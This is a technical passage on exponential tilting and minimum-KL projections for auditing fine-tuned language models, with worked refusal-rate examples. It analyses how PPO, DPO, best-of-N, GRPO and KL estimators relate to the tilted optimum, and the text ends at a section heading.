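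$$\mathrm{KL}(c\|a) = \mathbb{E}_c\Big[\log\frac{c}{p}\Big] + \mathbb{E}_c\Big[\log\frac{p}{a}\Big] = \mathrm{KL}(c\|p) + \mathrm{KL}(p\|a).$$

Since KL(c‖p) is zero only when $c$ is $p$, every other qualifying distribution is farther from the base than $p$ is. For the auditor's three measured probabilities, KL(tuned‖base) is 0.326 nats. The projection, which is the tilt with the same mean reward, accounts for 0.297 nats, and KL(tuned‖projection) is the remaining 0.029.

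### Fitting the multipliers by reweighting

The theorem gives the form of $p$ but not the values of the multipliers. Khalifa and colleagues find them without generating any text from a new model. They draw a large batch of responses from the base model and compute the statistics of each one. For a trial set of multipliers, response $x_j$ receives the weight $w_j = \exp(\sum_i\lambda_i\phi_i(x_j))$, and the weighted averages

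$$\hat\mu_i = \frac{\sum_j w_j\,\phi_i(x_j)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

estimate the averages that the tilted model would have. Gradient descent then adjusts the multipliers until these estimates are close to the targets.

With one yes-or-no statistic, we can find λ by hand. Suppose 100 of 1,000 base responses are refusals and the target refusal rate is 50%. The other 900 responses each keep a weight of 1, so each refusal must have a weight of 9, and λ = ln 9 ≈ 2.20.

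Khalifa and colleagues stopped adjusting once the sum of squared errors fell below 0.01. For a single rate, this tolerance allows an error of up to ten percentage points. An auditor should use a tighter tolerance, which requires little extra computation because each trial reuses the same samples.

Smith, Diamant and Trippe (2025), in *Calibrating Generative Models to Distributional Constraints*, fit the multipliers by maximising

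$$G(\lambda) = \sum_i\lambda_i\mu_i - \log \mathbb{E}_{a}\Big[\exp\Big(\sum_i\lambda_i\phi_i\Big)\Big],$$

where $\mu_i$ is the target for $\phi_i$. The slope of G with respect to $\lambda_i$ is the target minus the tilted model's average, so at the peak every requirement holds. G is concave, which rules out false peaks, and its height at the peak is KL(p‖a). One optimisation therefore gives both the multipliers and the cost of the change.

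In practice the average in G is computed from samples, and reweighting can't add responses that aren't among them. In a simulation, Smith and colleagues tried to raise the frequency of many independent features from 50% to 80% at once. With 100,000 samples, the fit usually had no solution beyond about 30 features. With 30 features, the reweighted responses must have 24 of them on average, and fewer than one base sample in a thousand has that many.

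The multipliers are easy to misread because, like regression coefficients, each one depends on which other statistics are in the list. For example, if refusals are usually short, the multiplier for refusal changes when the auditor adds length. If one statistic is an exact combination of the others, many sets of multipliers give the same $p$, so the individual multipliers are not well defined, although the projection and its KL still are.

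### What it costs to change a rate

When the only requirement is to move a behaviour from a base rate $q$ to a rate $m$, both the multiplier and the cost have simple formulas:

$$\lambda = \ln\frac{m(1-q)}{q(1-m)}, \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\|a) = m\ln\frac{m}{q} + (1-m)\ln\frac{1-m}{1-q}.$$

For a base rate of 10%:

| Target rate | Multiplier λ | Cost in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −∞ | 0.105 |
| 1% | −2.40 | 0.071 |
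| 20% | 0.81 | 0.044 |
| 50% | 2.20 | 0.511 |
| 90% | 4.39 | 1.758 |
| 99% | 6.79 | 2.225 |
| 100% | ∞ | 2.303 |

Going from 99% to 100% takes the multiplier from 6.79 to infinity but adds only 0.08 nats of relative entropy, so a huge multiplier need not mean a huge change. At 100% the relative entropy is ln(1/q), here ln 10, and the projection is the base model conditioned on the behaviour. Khalifa and colleagues prove this for any set of requirements that every output must meet, since all the allowed responses then have the same statistics.

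By the Pythagorean identity, the KL in the table is also the minimum for any model that meets the same constraint. A model whose KL from this base is 0.4 nats therefore can't refuse half the time, however its developers trained it.

Khalifa and colleagues say that methods that maximise a reward for each output cannot impose proportions, which is true without a KL penalty, because rewarding refusals then produces a model that always refuses. With a penalty, a reward of 2.20β per refusal raises the refusal rate to 50% if the base model refuses 10% of the time, and to 79% if it refuses 30% of the time. So a developer who wants a particular proportion has to set the reward according to how often the base model already shows the behaviour. Korbak's thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), treats RLHF as a special case of distribution matching, in which one first specifies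 a target distribution and then trains a model to approximate it.

### The GPT-2 experiments

Khalifa and colleagues tested their approach on GPT-2, a 2019 model that is tiny and obsolete by current standards, so the results are mainly of historical interest. They still show how far a network can fall short of a correctly chosen target.

The fitted multipliers give weights for whole responses, not single tokens, so Khalifa and colleagues trained a copy of GPT-2 to approximate $p$. Their algorithm samples from a proposal model, weights each sample by how much more probable it is under $p$ than under the proposal, and raises the trained model's log-probability of the sample in proportion to that weight. Whenever the trained model gets closer to $p$ than the proposal is, it becomes the new proposal. This training reduces KL(p‖trained), in which the trained model comes second rather than first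 as in the usual penalty. An auditor can skip this training because the tuned model already exists and the weights are enough for a comparison.

Seventeen of the experiments imposed a requirement on every output. Nine required a particular word, ranging in frequency from "US", in 7 of every 1,000 GPT-2 texts, to "amusing", in 6 of every 100,000. Four required a word from a topic list, such as kitchen terms, and four required a classifier to assign a particular label, such as "very positive". Khalifa and colleagues compared their method with three reinforcement learning baselines. One rewarded only meeting the requirement, one combined that reward with a KL penalty, and one used the unnormalised target probability as the reward.

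Training on the requirement alone soon satisfied it, but moved the model far from GPT-2 and produced repetitive text such as "performance performance performance". With the target probability as the reward, the model for "very positive" text gave the same sentence in all 10,000 samples. The KL-penalised baseline met the requirements slightly more often than the distributional method but was less stable and less varied, and on the same task two sentences made up about 80% of its samples. The distributional method had the most varied output overall, though after 30,000 steps some of its outputs still did not meet the requirement.

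The repetition in the penalised baseline is odd. All very positive sentences earn the same reward, so at the exact optimum they would keep the relative odds they had under GPT-2. If the run had reached that optimum, those two sentences would have to make up about 80% of GPT-2's own very positive output, which is hard to believe, so training probably did not reach it.

For proportions, Khalifa and colleagues used a GPT-2 that they had fine-tuned on Wikipedia biographies.

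| Experiment | Statistic | Base | Target | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One proportion | Women | 7.4% | 50% | about 36% |
| Four proportions at once | Art | 10.9% | 40% | 31.6% |
| | Science | 1.5% | 40% | about 20% |
| | Business | 10.9% | 10% | 10.2% |
| | Sports | 19.5% | 10% | 11.9% |
| Proportion plus a requirement on every output | Women | 7.4% | 50% | 28.8% |
| | Science | 1.2% | 100% | 74.7% |

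All the averages moved toward their targets, but several stopped well short. The target for women was not especially far away. By the binary formula, reaching it requires a multiplier of 2.53 and a relative entropy of 0.65 nats from the base model.

In *Sampling from Discrete Energy-Based Models with Quality/Efficiency Trade-offs*, Eikema, Kruszewski and colleagues (2021) showed that most of the shortfall came from the training step. They took the model trained to write biographies of scientists, half of them women, and selectively discarded samples to bring the rest closer to the exact tilt. Keeping one sample in ten gave 44.8% women and 99.7% scientists, and keeping one in a thousand gave 49.5% and 99.8%. The fitted tilt had therefore been close to right, but the network had failed to match it. They measured that 1.8% of the base model's biographies were of scientists and 0.14% were of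 women scientists. These rates imply that the exact tilt has a relative entropy of about 4.6 nats from the base model, of which 4.0 nats come from making every subject a scientist.

The requirement applies to the statistic, however crude. Eikema and colleagues counted a biography as a scientist's if it contained any word from a list, and as a woman's if it had enough female pronouns relative to male ones. Their examples of scientists' biographies include one of a writer and translator who specialises in the history of show business.

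### Which behaviours fit

Many behaviours that matter to an auditor are averages of some number computed from one response, or become so with a little rewriting. Here are some examples, with made-up targets:

| Behaviour | Statistic | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | φ = 1 for a refusal, otherwise 0 | E[φ] = 0.5 |
| Average length | φ = number of words | E[φ] = 120 |
| Spread of lengths | φ and φ² | E[φ] = 120, E[φ²] = 16,000 |
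| Share of very long answers | φ = 1 above 500 words, otherwise 0 | E[φ] = 0.01 |
| Correlation between two statistics | φ₁φ₂, along with φ₁, φ₂ and their squares | a target for each |
| Rate of φ₂ among responses with φ₁ | φ₁(φ₂ − c) | E[φ₁(φ₂ − c)] = 0 |

The requirements on spread give a standard deviation of 40 words. They have to fix both the mean and the average square, because the variance is the average square minus the square of the mean, and so isn't an average of a per-response number. Correlations need the extra requirements for the same reason. An auditor can also fix most of a statistic's distribution by setting the share of responses below each of several cutoffs. Smith and colleagues did this for models that design proteins, with up to 99 pairs of cutoffs on the amounts of two structural elements.

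Constraining a conditional rate can also change how often the condition occurs. Suppose that on some medical question the base model gives a dose in 20% of its responses and includes a warning in 30% of those. We want a warning with 90% of doses, so we require E[φ₁(φ₂ − 0.9)] = 0, where φ₁ is 1 if a response gives a dose and 0 otherwise, and φ₂ is defined the same way for a warning. A model can move towards this by adding warnings or by giving fewer doses. The minimum relative entropy change does both, so the share of responses with a dose falls from 20% to about 10%. To keep the share at 20%, we must add the constraint E[φ₁] = 0.2, which raises the minimum relative entropy from 0.116 to 0.159 nats.

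If two models both meet a moment constraint, so does a model that tosses a coin before each response to decide which of them answers. A requirement on entropy fails this test, because a model that always answers "heads" and a model that always answers "tails" both have zero entropy, but their combination has entropy ln 2. Entropy is the average of −log π(y), which depends on the model π whose behaviour we are trying to specify. The base model's log-probability of a response is fixed in advance, so we can constrain its average. Tilting by it raises every base probability to some power and renormalises. Jelassi and colleagues recount that Braverman and colleagues used such a tilt in 2019 to correct a drift in the entropy of generated text.

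Similarly, variety across repeated answers cannot be written as a moment constraint because it concerns pairs of responses. The chance that two answers to the same prompt are identical is the sum of the squared response probabilities, which is not the average of any fixed statistic of a single response.

Whether calibration can be written as a moment constraint depends on how confidence is defined. If a model writes "I am 80% sure" in its answers, the share of those answers that are correct is a conditional rate, which can be written as a moment constraint. If confidence is the probability the model assigns to an answer, the statistic depends on the model, so it doesn't qualify. Common summary scores don't qualify either, because they add up the absolute gaps between confidence and accuracy, and that sum isn't an average of a per-response number.

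A change in the worst case can't be stated as a moment constraint. A finite tilt never removes a response from the support, so the worst possible response is the same before and after the tilt. An auditor can instead limit the probability of responses above some level of harm, but this doesn't limit how bad those responses can be.

### One multiplier for all prompts, or one for each

Khalifa and colleagues' models generated text without a prompt, so there was only one distribution to tilt. An assistant has a distribution for each prompt, so the constraint can apply either to the average over prompts or to each prompt separately.

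Suppose the base model refuses two equally common prompts 2% and 18% of the time, an average of 10%. If the model must refuse 50% of the time on average, the smallest change uses the same Lagrange multiplier, 2.70, for both prompts. The rates become 23% and 77%, and the average relative entropy is 0.60 nats. If the model must refuse each prompt 50% of the time, the multipliers are 3.89 and 1.52, and the average relative entropy is 0.77 nats. Applying the binary formula to the pooled rates of 10% and 50% gives 0.51 nats, which is too low because pooling allows the second prompt to become more common, and fine-tuning can't change which prompts people send.

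With a single multiplier, an auditor can also predict behaviour on new prompts and test that prediction. Separate multipliers, one for each prompt, give no such prediction and add many free parameters, since 200 prompts and one statistic require 200 multipliers. They can still be wrong about details within a prompt, such as the mix of wordings among refusals.

Smith and colleagues set a separate requirement for each prompt given to Gemma-2-9B-IT, a nine-billion-parameter model from Google. The prompts asked for children's stories about characters in various professions. In the original model's stories about a lawyer, the lawyer was female only 18% of the time. They scored each story 1 if the character was a woman, −1 if the character was a man and 0 if the text was unclear, with a target average of zero for each profession. A single small set of extra weights had to meet this target for every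 profession.

They tried two methods and compared both with Khalifa and colleagues' algorithm. Training towards the fitted tilt did slightly better than the older algorithm at the same distance from the base model. Penalising the squared error in the averages directly, alongside a KL term, left less than a third as much imbalance as the older algorithm but moved the model farther from the base. On six professions left out of training, the second method improved four and made two worse. Each profession had its own requirement, so the objective did not determine what should happen on professions outside the training set.

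### Training on feature averages directly

Jelassi and colleagues turned the matching of averages into a general training method, which they call energy-based fine-tuning. Their statistics are internal activations. A frozen copy of the starting model reads the prompt and a completion, and its activations at a quarter, half and three quarters of its depth form a feature vector with thousands of entries. The loss is the squared distance between the average features of the model's own completions and those of the reference text:

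$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\big\|\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}[\phi(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim \text{data}}[\phi(x,y)]\,\big\|^2.$$

For each context, the model writes four completions, each eight tokens long in the coding tasks. A completion's reward rises as its features get closer to those of the reference and falls as they get closer to those of the other three completions, which discourages the model from writing similar completions. The main results also use rescaled features, and some runs add the ordinary next-token loss.

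They compared this with supervised fine-tuning and with reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, where the reward is 1 if the generated code passes all its unit tests. The table shows the results for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on coding questions. Accuracy is the average over three benchmarks. Lower is better in the last two columns.

| Training | Accuracy, single most likely answer | Solved at least once in 16 tries | Next-token loss on held-out text | Feature loss |
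|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.484 | 0.715 | 0.338 | 0.361 |
| Supervised | 0.483 | 0.728 | 0.289 | 0.315 |
| Verifiable reward | 0.535 | 0.752 | 0.774 | 0.442 |
| Feature matching | 0.548 | 0.771 | 0.207 | 0.258 |

Feature matching did about as well as the verifiable reward without running any tests, and better than supervised training even on the next-token loss that supervised training minimises. The verifiable reward had higher accuracy on a single random try when training began from a supervised checkpoint (0.529 against 0.508). It also did slightly better on programming languages absent from the training data. Feature matching is much slower than supervised training. One pass through the coding data took about 36 hours on two GPUs in an implementation the paper describes as under-optimised, compared with half an hour on one GPU for supervised training.

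Jelassi and colleagues prove that if the loss also includes a KL penalty towards a reference model, the optimum is an exponential tilt of that model, with a separate vector of multipliers for each prompt. Their experiments leave this penalty out. Without it, the feature loss is the same for every model with the right feature averages, however far that model is from the base. The rescaling takes the method further from the theorem, because the updates no longer follow the gradient of a particular loss. The verifiable-reward runs had no KL penalty either, so their objective didn't limit how far their other averages could drift.

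The experiments are good evidence that feature averages are a useful training signal, but they do not show that training ended at the smallest change. One could test this by fitting a weighted sum of the features to the log-ratio on some responses and measuring how well it predicts the log-ratio on others. A fit that used thousands of features and separate weights for every prompt would be weak evidence unless its predictions were accurate on the held-out responses.

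## Checking whether the training method aims at the tilted distribution

Before fitting any multipliers, an auditor can check whether the developers trained the model towards an exponential tilt. Some training methods have the tilt as their exact optimum, some have a different optimum that resembles it, and some have no unique optimum. Even when the tilt is the exact optimum, a training run can stop well short of it.

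### PPO with the penalty in the reward

The classic RLHF algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), published by Schulman and colleagues in 2017. The training software subtracts β times each response's log-ratio from its reward-model score. A second network estimates the expected score at each point in the response. PPO then makes tokens more likely if they led to a better result than expected, and less likely if they led to a worse one. It also limits how far one update can move a token's probability, which slows training without changing the goal.

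The average penalised score is the KL-penalised objective, so training aims at the tilted distribution. Lambert's *Lecture 10* describes this training as minimising KL(trained‖tilt), which follows from the shortfall identity. An auditor who has the reward model and β can therefore test the prediction that, within a prompt, each response's log-ratio should equal its reward divided by β, plus a constant.

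The β in the configuration file may not be the right one to use. The first RLHF work on language models set a target KL and adjusted β during training. β rose by up to 2% per update when the measured KL was above the target and fell by up to 2% when it was below. The run therefore aimed at a tilt with the chosen KL, and the β to use is the one it settled on. Other developers periodically replace the reference model with the current model. If every stage reached its optimum with the same reward, the result would still be a tilt of the original base model, and two stages at β = 0.1 would give the same model as one stage at β = 0.05.

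Extra terms in the objective are a bigger problem. For example, the training objective for OpenAI's InstructGPT also rewarded the model for assigning high probability to pretraining text, to fix drops in performance on public benchmarks. The derivation of the tilted distribution does not cover such terms.

### DPO

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips both the reward model and the sampling. Its loss comes from solving the tilt formula for the reward:

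$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_0(y|x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

The reward-model loss uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the unknown log Z cancels. Putting the model in training, π, in place of π* gives a loss that needs only the preference pairs and two sets of probabilities:

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_c|x)}{\pi_0(y_c|x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_r|x)}{\pi_0(y_r|x)}\right).$$

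A DPO model's log-ratios to the base model match the annotators' rewards divided by β, up to a constant for each prompt, if annotators choose according to the logistic formula, there is enough data, a chain of comparisons links every possible response to every other, and training finds the minimum. The constant is then determined because probabilities add up to one. This match is more informative than the fact that the model is a tilt of the base model, since any model with the same support is a tilt by its own log-ratio.

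In real data, some responses are not linked by any chain of comparisons. Monteiro Paes and colleagues give the example of annotators who compare step-by-step answers only with each other, and direct answers only with each other. The loss then does not depend on how the two groups compare. They raise this as a problem for reward models, but DPO has the same weakness because it uses the same loss. In the three-response example, suppose annotators compare only B and C. With β = 1, the exact tilt gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.279, 0.379 and 0.343. A model with probabilities of 0.900, 0.0525 and 0.0475 has the same odds of B against C, and so the same loss.

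Unanimous preferences cause another difficulty. If annotators choose C over B 73% of the time, the loss is lowest when the reward gap is 1. If they choose C every time, or if the data contain only one judgement of the pair, a larger gap always lowers the loss, whatever the value of β. The length of training, the learning rate and whatever the network shares between responses then limit the change. DPO can also lower the probability of both responses in a pair, as long as the rejected one falls further, so some developers add a next-token loss on the chosen responses, which changes the target again.

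### Best-of-N sampling

Best-of-N sampling involves no training. The software draws N responses from the base model, scores them and returns the one with the highest reward. Suppose no two responses have the same reward, and let $u(y)$ be the share of the base model's responses that score no higher than $y$. When the possible responses are so numerous that each is individually rare, best-of-N multiplies the base probability of $y$ by $N\,u(y)^{N-1}$, so its log-ratio is

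$$\log N + (N-1)\log u(y).$$

This is an exponential tilt, but by the log of the reward's rank instead of the reward itself. Averaging the log-ratio gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{best-of-}N\,\|\,\text{base}) = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}.$$

When ties or repeated samples are possible, the formula is an upper bound. It gives 0.64 nats for N = 4, 1.84 for N = 16 and 8.21 for N = 10,000.

In the three-response example, best-of-3 gives probabilities of 0.216, 0.513 and 0.271, with a mean reward of 1.055. The reward-tilted distribution with the same mean has a KL of 0.288 nats from the base model, compared with 0.325 for best-of-3. The difference in KL is small, but best-of-3 gives response B 51% of the time, compared with 38% for the tilt.

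*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) shows when the best-of-N and tilted distributions agree. With continuous rewards, they are identical only if rewards have a maximum and become exponentially rarer below it, which makes the log of the rank a linear function of the reward. The conditions are looser for long responses. For responses of $m$ tokens, N grows as $e^{m\delta}$, where δ is the allowed KL per token. If each token depends only on a fixed window of earlier text and the reward is a sum of local scores, then KL(best-of-N‖tilt) divided by $m$ goes to zero as $m$ increases. Yang and colleagues proved this for independent tokens in 2024.

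The theorem gives an auditor limited reassurance. The total KL between the two distributions can still grow with length, as long as it grows more slowly than $m$. The required N is also large, about 22,000 responses for a budget of 0.01 nats per token over 1,000 tokens. In addition, a reward for a correct final answer is not a sum of local scores.

Developers sometimes train a model on the winning responses. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) explains that this supervised step minimises relative entropy with the two distributions in the opposite order from KL-penalised reinforcement learning. Both methods would give the same model if the fit were exact, but they would produce different errors if it were not.

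### GRPO

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, does without PPO's second network. For each prompt the model writes a group of $G$ responses, and each response's advantage is its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. The penalty on a sampled response is

$$D = \frac{\pi_0}{\pi} - \log\frac{\pi_0}{\pi} - 1.$$

Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, asked where this procedure comes to rest. Let $P(y)$ be the expected advantage of response $y$ in a group whose other members come from the current model. GRPO draws its samples from the model as it stood before the update, $\pi_{\text{old}}$, so for one prompt it maximises

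$$\sum_y \pi(y)P(y) - \beta\sum_y \pi_{\text{old}}(y)\left[\frac{\pi_0(y)}{\pi(y)} - \log\frac{\pi_0(y)}{\pi(y)} - 1\right].$$

At a stationary policy, the best update is no change. To find it, differentiate with respect to $\pi(y)$, add a constant μ to keep the probabilities summing to one, and then set $\pi_{\text{old}} = \pi$:

$$P(y) - \beta\left(1 - \frac{\pi_0(y)}{\pi(y)}\right) - \mu = 0.$$

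Multiplying by $\pi(y)$ and summing over responses shows that μ is the average of $P$ under π. Writing $a(y)$ for $P(y)$ minus that average,

$$\pi(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)}{1 - a(y)/\beta}.$$

The usual KL penalty would put $\log(\pi/\pi_0)$ where this derivation has $1 - \pi_0/\pi$, and the solution would be exponential. GRPO's penalty correctly estimates KL(trained‖reference), but at a stationary policy it has the same gradient as KL(reference‖trained).

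The two factors are nearly equal for small changes. At $a/\beta = 0.1$, GRPO multiplies the probability by 1.111 and the exponential multiplies it by 1.105. At 0.9, the factors are 10 for GRPO and 2.46 for the exponential, and at −5 they are 0.17 and 0.007. For a given $a/\beta$, GRPO therefore boosts the best responses more and suppresses bad ones less.

The advantage itself depends on the trained model, so the comparison needs a complete solution. Vojnovic and Yun give one for questions with two possible answers. Suppose the base model gives the right answer 10% of the time, and the reward is 1 for right and 0 for wrong:

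| β | Exponential tilt | GRPO, groups of two | GRPO, very large groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15.5% | 17.1% | 33.6% |
| 1 | 23.2% | 31.6% | 59.2% |
| 0.5 | 45.1% | 58.5% | 83.8% |
| 0.2 | 94.3% | 82.4% | 96.9% |
| 0.04 | over 99.99% | 96.4% | 99.9% |

The last β was the default in a popular training library when the paper was written. An auditor who put GRPO's β into the tilt formula would get the size of the change badly wrong.

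Even so, the change can keep the same form. With a pass-or-fail reward, all correct responses to a prompt have the same advantage, so GRPO multiplies their probabilities by the same factor. The incorrect responses likewise share a factor of their own. The stationary policy is then a tilt by correctness, but with a different multiplier for each prompt. At β = 0.5 and with very large groups, the multiplier is 6.0 if the base model is right 1% of the time and 2.9 if it is right half the time. The ordinary objective would use 2 for both. In *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain that hard prompts get an extra push because dividing by the standard deviation makes training follow the slope of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$, which is steepest when the pass rate $p$ is near 0 or 1.

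Graded rewards also change the form of the distribution. In the three-response example, large-group GRPO with β of about 1.5 reaches the same mean reward as the tilt with β = 1. It gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.325, 0.285 and 0.389, so the middle response is less common than under the tilt. Its KL from the base model is only about 0.02 nats more than the tilt's, so the tilt would still account for about 94% of it.

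Two changes to GRPO restore the exponential form. The first weights each penalty term by $\pi/\pi_{\text{old}}$, which gives the penalty the same gradient as KL(trained‖reference). With this change alone, the factor multiplying the reference probabilities is exponential in the advantage, but the advantage still depends on the trained model, and there can be more than one solution when groups are large. The second change removes the division by the standard deviation. With both changes, the optimum is the ordinary tilt with multiplier $(1 - 1/G)/\beta$, where $G$ is the group size. For groups of 16, this is about 6% smaller than $1/\beta$.

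Vojnovic and Yun leave out GRPO's clipping and apply the penalty to whole responses, whereas most software applies it token by token. Their formula is therefore only an approximate guide to what GRPO does in a real run.

### K1, K3 and biased gradients

GRPO's penalty belongs to a pair of estimators that Schulman described in 2020. For a token sampled from the model in training, with $\rho = \pi_0/\pi$ as the ratio of its two probabilities, they are

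$$\text{K1} = -\log\rho, \qquad \text{K3} = \rho - 1 - \log\rho.$$

Both estimators average to KL(trained‖reference), because ρ averages one under the trained model. K3 is never negative and usually varies less from sample to sample, so many developers prefer it.

However, training uses the slope of the KL, and an estimator with the correct average can still give the wrong slope. When the weights change, the estimator's average changes because both its value on each response and the probability of sampling that response change. If developers add the estimator to the loss, automatic differentiation includes only the change in value. If they subtract it from the reward, training includes only the change in sampling probability. K1's change in value averages zero, so K1 gives the whole slope in the reward and none of it in the loss. K3 gives the correct slope only when training includes both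 changes.

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tested all four combinations in *A Comedy of Estimators*. The table shows their training results alongside a worked example in which the reference model refuses 10% of the time. The slopes show how fast the penalty appears to rise as the trained model's refusal rate increases, starting from either 50% or 1%.

| Estimator and place | Slope at 50% | Slope at 1% | Training runs |
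|---|---|---|---|
| Exact KL | 2.20 | −2.40 | |
| K1 in reward | 2.20 | −2.40 | Stable |
| K1 in loss | 0 | 0 | Often unstable |
| K3 in reward | 0.60 | +6.69 | Partial or complete collapse |
| K3 in loss | 1.60 | −9.09 | Stable |

A model that refuses 1% of the time should move back up towards 10%, so the slope there should be negative. Putting K3 in the reward gives the slope the wrong sign, which drives refusals even lower. The same thing happens to any token that the trained model has made much rarer than the reference model, which probably helps explain the collapses.

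Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on competition mathematics, with β at 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. K3 in the reward failed at every value for both models. K1 in the loss should behave like no penalty, apart from added noise. With it, Llama was unstable at every β except 0.1, while Qwen was stable at 0.05 and unstable at 1. K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss were both stable, and K1 in the reward gave more accurate models. At β = 0.05, its accuracy was higher than that of K3 in the loss by a relative average of 6% on mathematics and 19% on university science questions for Qwen, and by 16% and 4% for Llama.

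These experiments measured accuracy and stability, not how close the trained model came to the tilted distribution. The difference matters because training with K3 in the loss runs smoothly but towards a different target. At each token, this loss term penalises KL(reference‖trained), using text that the trained model wrote.

Shah and colleagues recommend putting K1 in the reward by default, but this advice does not apply to standard GRPO. Their main experiments used a method that subtracts a baseline from the reward without dividing by the standard deviation. Yao and colleagues show that when GRPO normalises a reward that already includes the penalty, the penalty changes the normalisation and distorts the objective. They instead compute the advantage from the original reward and then subtract the penalty, which for each token includes the log-ratios of all later tokens. This corrects the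 penalty's gradient but keeps GRPO's unusual weighting of prompts.

### How close trained models come to the tilt

Monteiro Paes and colleagues measured how much reward real methods obtain for their KL. They used a one-billion-parameter Pythia model for their summarisation task and the seven-billion-parameter Zephyr for their safety task. By reweighting 10,000 base responses per prompt, for values of β from 0.01 to 10, they traced the frontier, the highest reward available at each KL, without training anything. They then trained models with PPO, GRPO and DPO under many settings. The best reward gains within the frontier's KL range were:

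| Method | Safety | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated limit | 2.764 | 0.387 |
| Best-of-N | 2.722 (98%) | 0.385 (99%) |
| GRPO | 2.117 (77%) | 0.282 (73%) |
| PPO | 2.084 (75%) | 0.187 (48%) |
| DPO | 1.690 (61%) | 0.218 (56%) |

The PPO figure for summaries leaves out two runs, with gains of 0.214 and 0.212, that the researchers considered too noisy. The trained models fell below the frontier at every KL tested. Repeating PPO and GRPO with five random seeds did not change the overall result. However, PPO had a larger area under its reward–KL curve than GRPO on every seed, so the ranking of those two depends on the measure.

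The shortfall identity converts these reward gaps into distances from the tilt. A model whose reward is $g$ below the frontier is $g/\beta$ nats from the tilt with the same average KL. Where the frontier is nearly flat, β is small, so a small loss of reward can mean a large distance. The 98% figure for best-of-N is therefore weaker evidence of closeness to the tilt than it seems.

The agreement at the high-KL end of the frontier is partly built into the calculation. Reweighting 10,000 samples can never give a KL estimate above log 10,000 = 9.21, and the safety frontier stops at 9.14. As β approaches zero, nearly all the weight goes to the best of the 10,000 samples, which is the one best-of-10,000 would return. The agreement is more informative at lower KL, where 1,000 and 10,000 samples gave nearly the same frontier.

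PPO's shortfall is the most informative for an auditor, because PPO aims at the tilted distribution and still missed it by a wide margin. The researchers suggest that training may use too few samples per prompt, or that the rewards may be badly calibrated, but they did not test either explanation. Some of GRPO's shortfall is expected because it aims at a different target. DPO trains on preference data and does not use the reward model that scored it, so its gap reflects both poor optimisation and a difference in rewards. DPO's results also depended heavily on the learning rate, so knowing β is not enough to predict the trained model. On the safety task with β = 0.01, the best gain was 1.690 at the lowest learning rate and 0.516 at a rate ten times higher.

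These are small models by current standards, and a larger developer might get closer to the frontier. An auditor can check this by repeating the calculation, which requires only the reward model and samples from the two models.

### Training without a penalty

Many recent recipes set β to zero. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) cites several 2025 papers that found better performance without KL regularisation. Lambert reports that GLM-5 and Kimi K3 use no KL penalty, and that his own team dropped it from a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, where a small penalty had made collapses less severe but lowered the reward. He argues that in long tasks with many tool calls, the more pressing problem is that the model in training drifts away from the slightly different copy that generates its samples. Newer methods control that drift instead of the distance from the base model.

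Without a penalty, every model that always earns the maximum reward is optimal. A model that keeps the base model's mix of correct answers scores the same as one that gives a single correct answer every time. If the result is close to the smallest change from the base model, the training process must be the reason.

There is some evidence that the training method aims at the tilted distribution. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared models that had learned a new task equally well, and found that reinforcement learning ended closer to the base model than supervised fine-tuning. They argue that on-policy training, in which the model learns from its own current responses, favours solutions with a small KL divergence from the base model. According to Lambert's summary, on-policy data accounted for the whole difference in how much the models forgot, and penalising bad responses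 had no discernible effect.

A small example shows why this can happen, and why the result need not be the minimum. Suppose A is now wrong and B and C are both right, with the same base probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. The closest model that is always right gives B 75% of the time and C 25%, and its KL from the base is 0.92 nats. Supervised training on examples that contain only C also makes every answer right, but the KL is then 2.30 nats. On-policy training starts from what the model already does, so it is unlikely to produce a model that gives only C.

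Training does not follow the tilt's path either. Suppose each response has its own adjustable score and training follows the exact gradient of the pass rate. The model samples B more often than C, so training reinforces B more. By the time 95% of answers are right, B makes up 92% of the right ones, and KL(trained‖base) is 0.79 nats, compared with 0.70 for the tilt with the same pass rate. Stopping there limits the KL but does not produce the tilt. A different update rule, which multiplies each probability by an exponential of its advantage, would stay exactly on the tilt's path. Real networks share weights between responses, so how far their training departs from that path has to be measured.

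Shenfeld and colleagues therefore give an auditor reason to expect a modest KL from on-policy training, but not a minimal one. This reason is weaker when large training systems save time by generating responses with an out-of-date copy of the model. In Shah and colleagues' experiments with such delays, training was unstable without a KL penalty, but stable with K1 penalties in the reward and K3 penalties in the loss.

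The confidence ratings below concern how far an auditor can assume the tilt before measuring anything.

| Recipe | Implied target | Confidence in the reading |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, K1 in the reward | Tilt by reward, multiplier 1/β | High for the target, moderate for the trained model |
| DPO | The same tilt, given ideal data and optimisation | Moderate where the data compare responses, low elsewhere |
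| Best-of-N | Tilt by log rank, multiplier N − 1 | High for log rank, moderate for the reward itself |
| GRPO, pass-or-fail reward | Roughly a tilt by correctness, with a multiplier for each prompt | Moderate |
| GRPO, graded reward | Base probability divided by 1 − a/β | Low for large changes |
| GRPO with both corrections | Tilt by reward, multiplier (1 − 1/G)/β | As for PPO |
| On-policy training, β = 0 or early stopping | None that the objective selects | Low |

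## Identifying changes that tilting cannot produce

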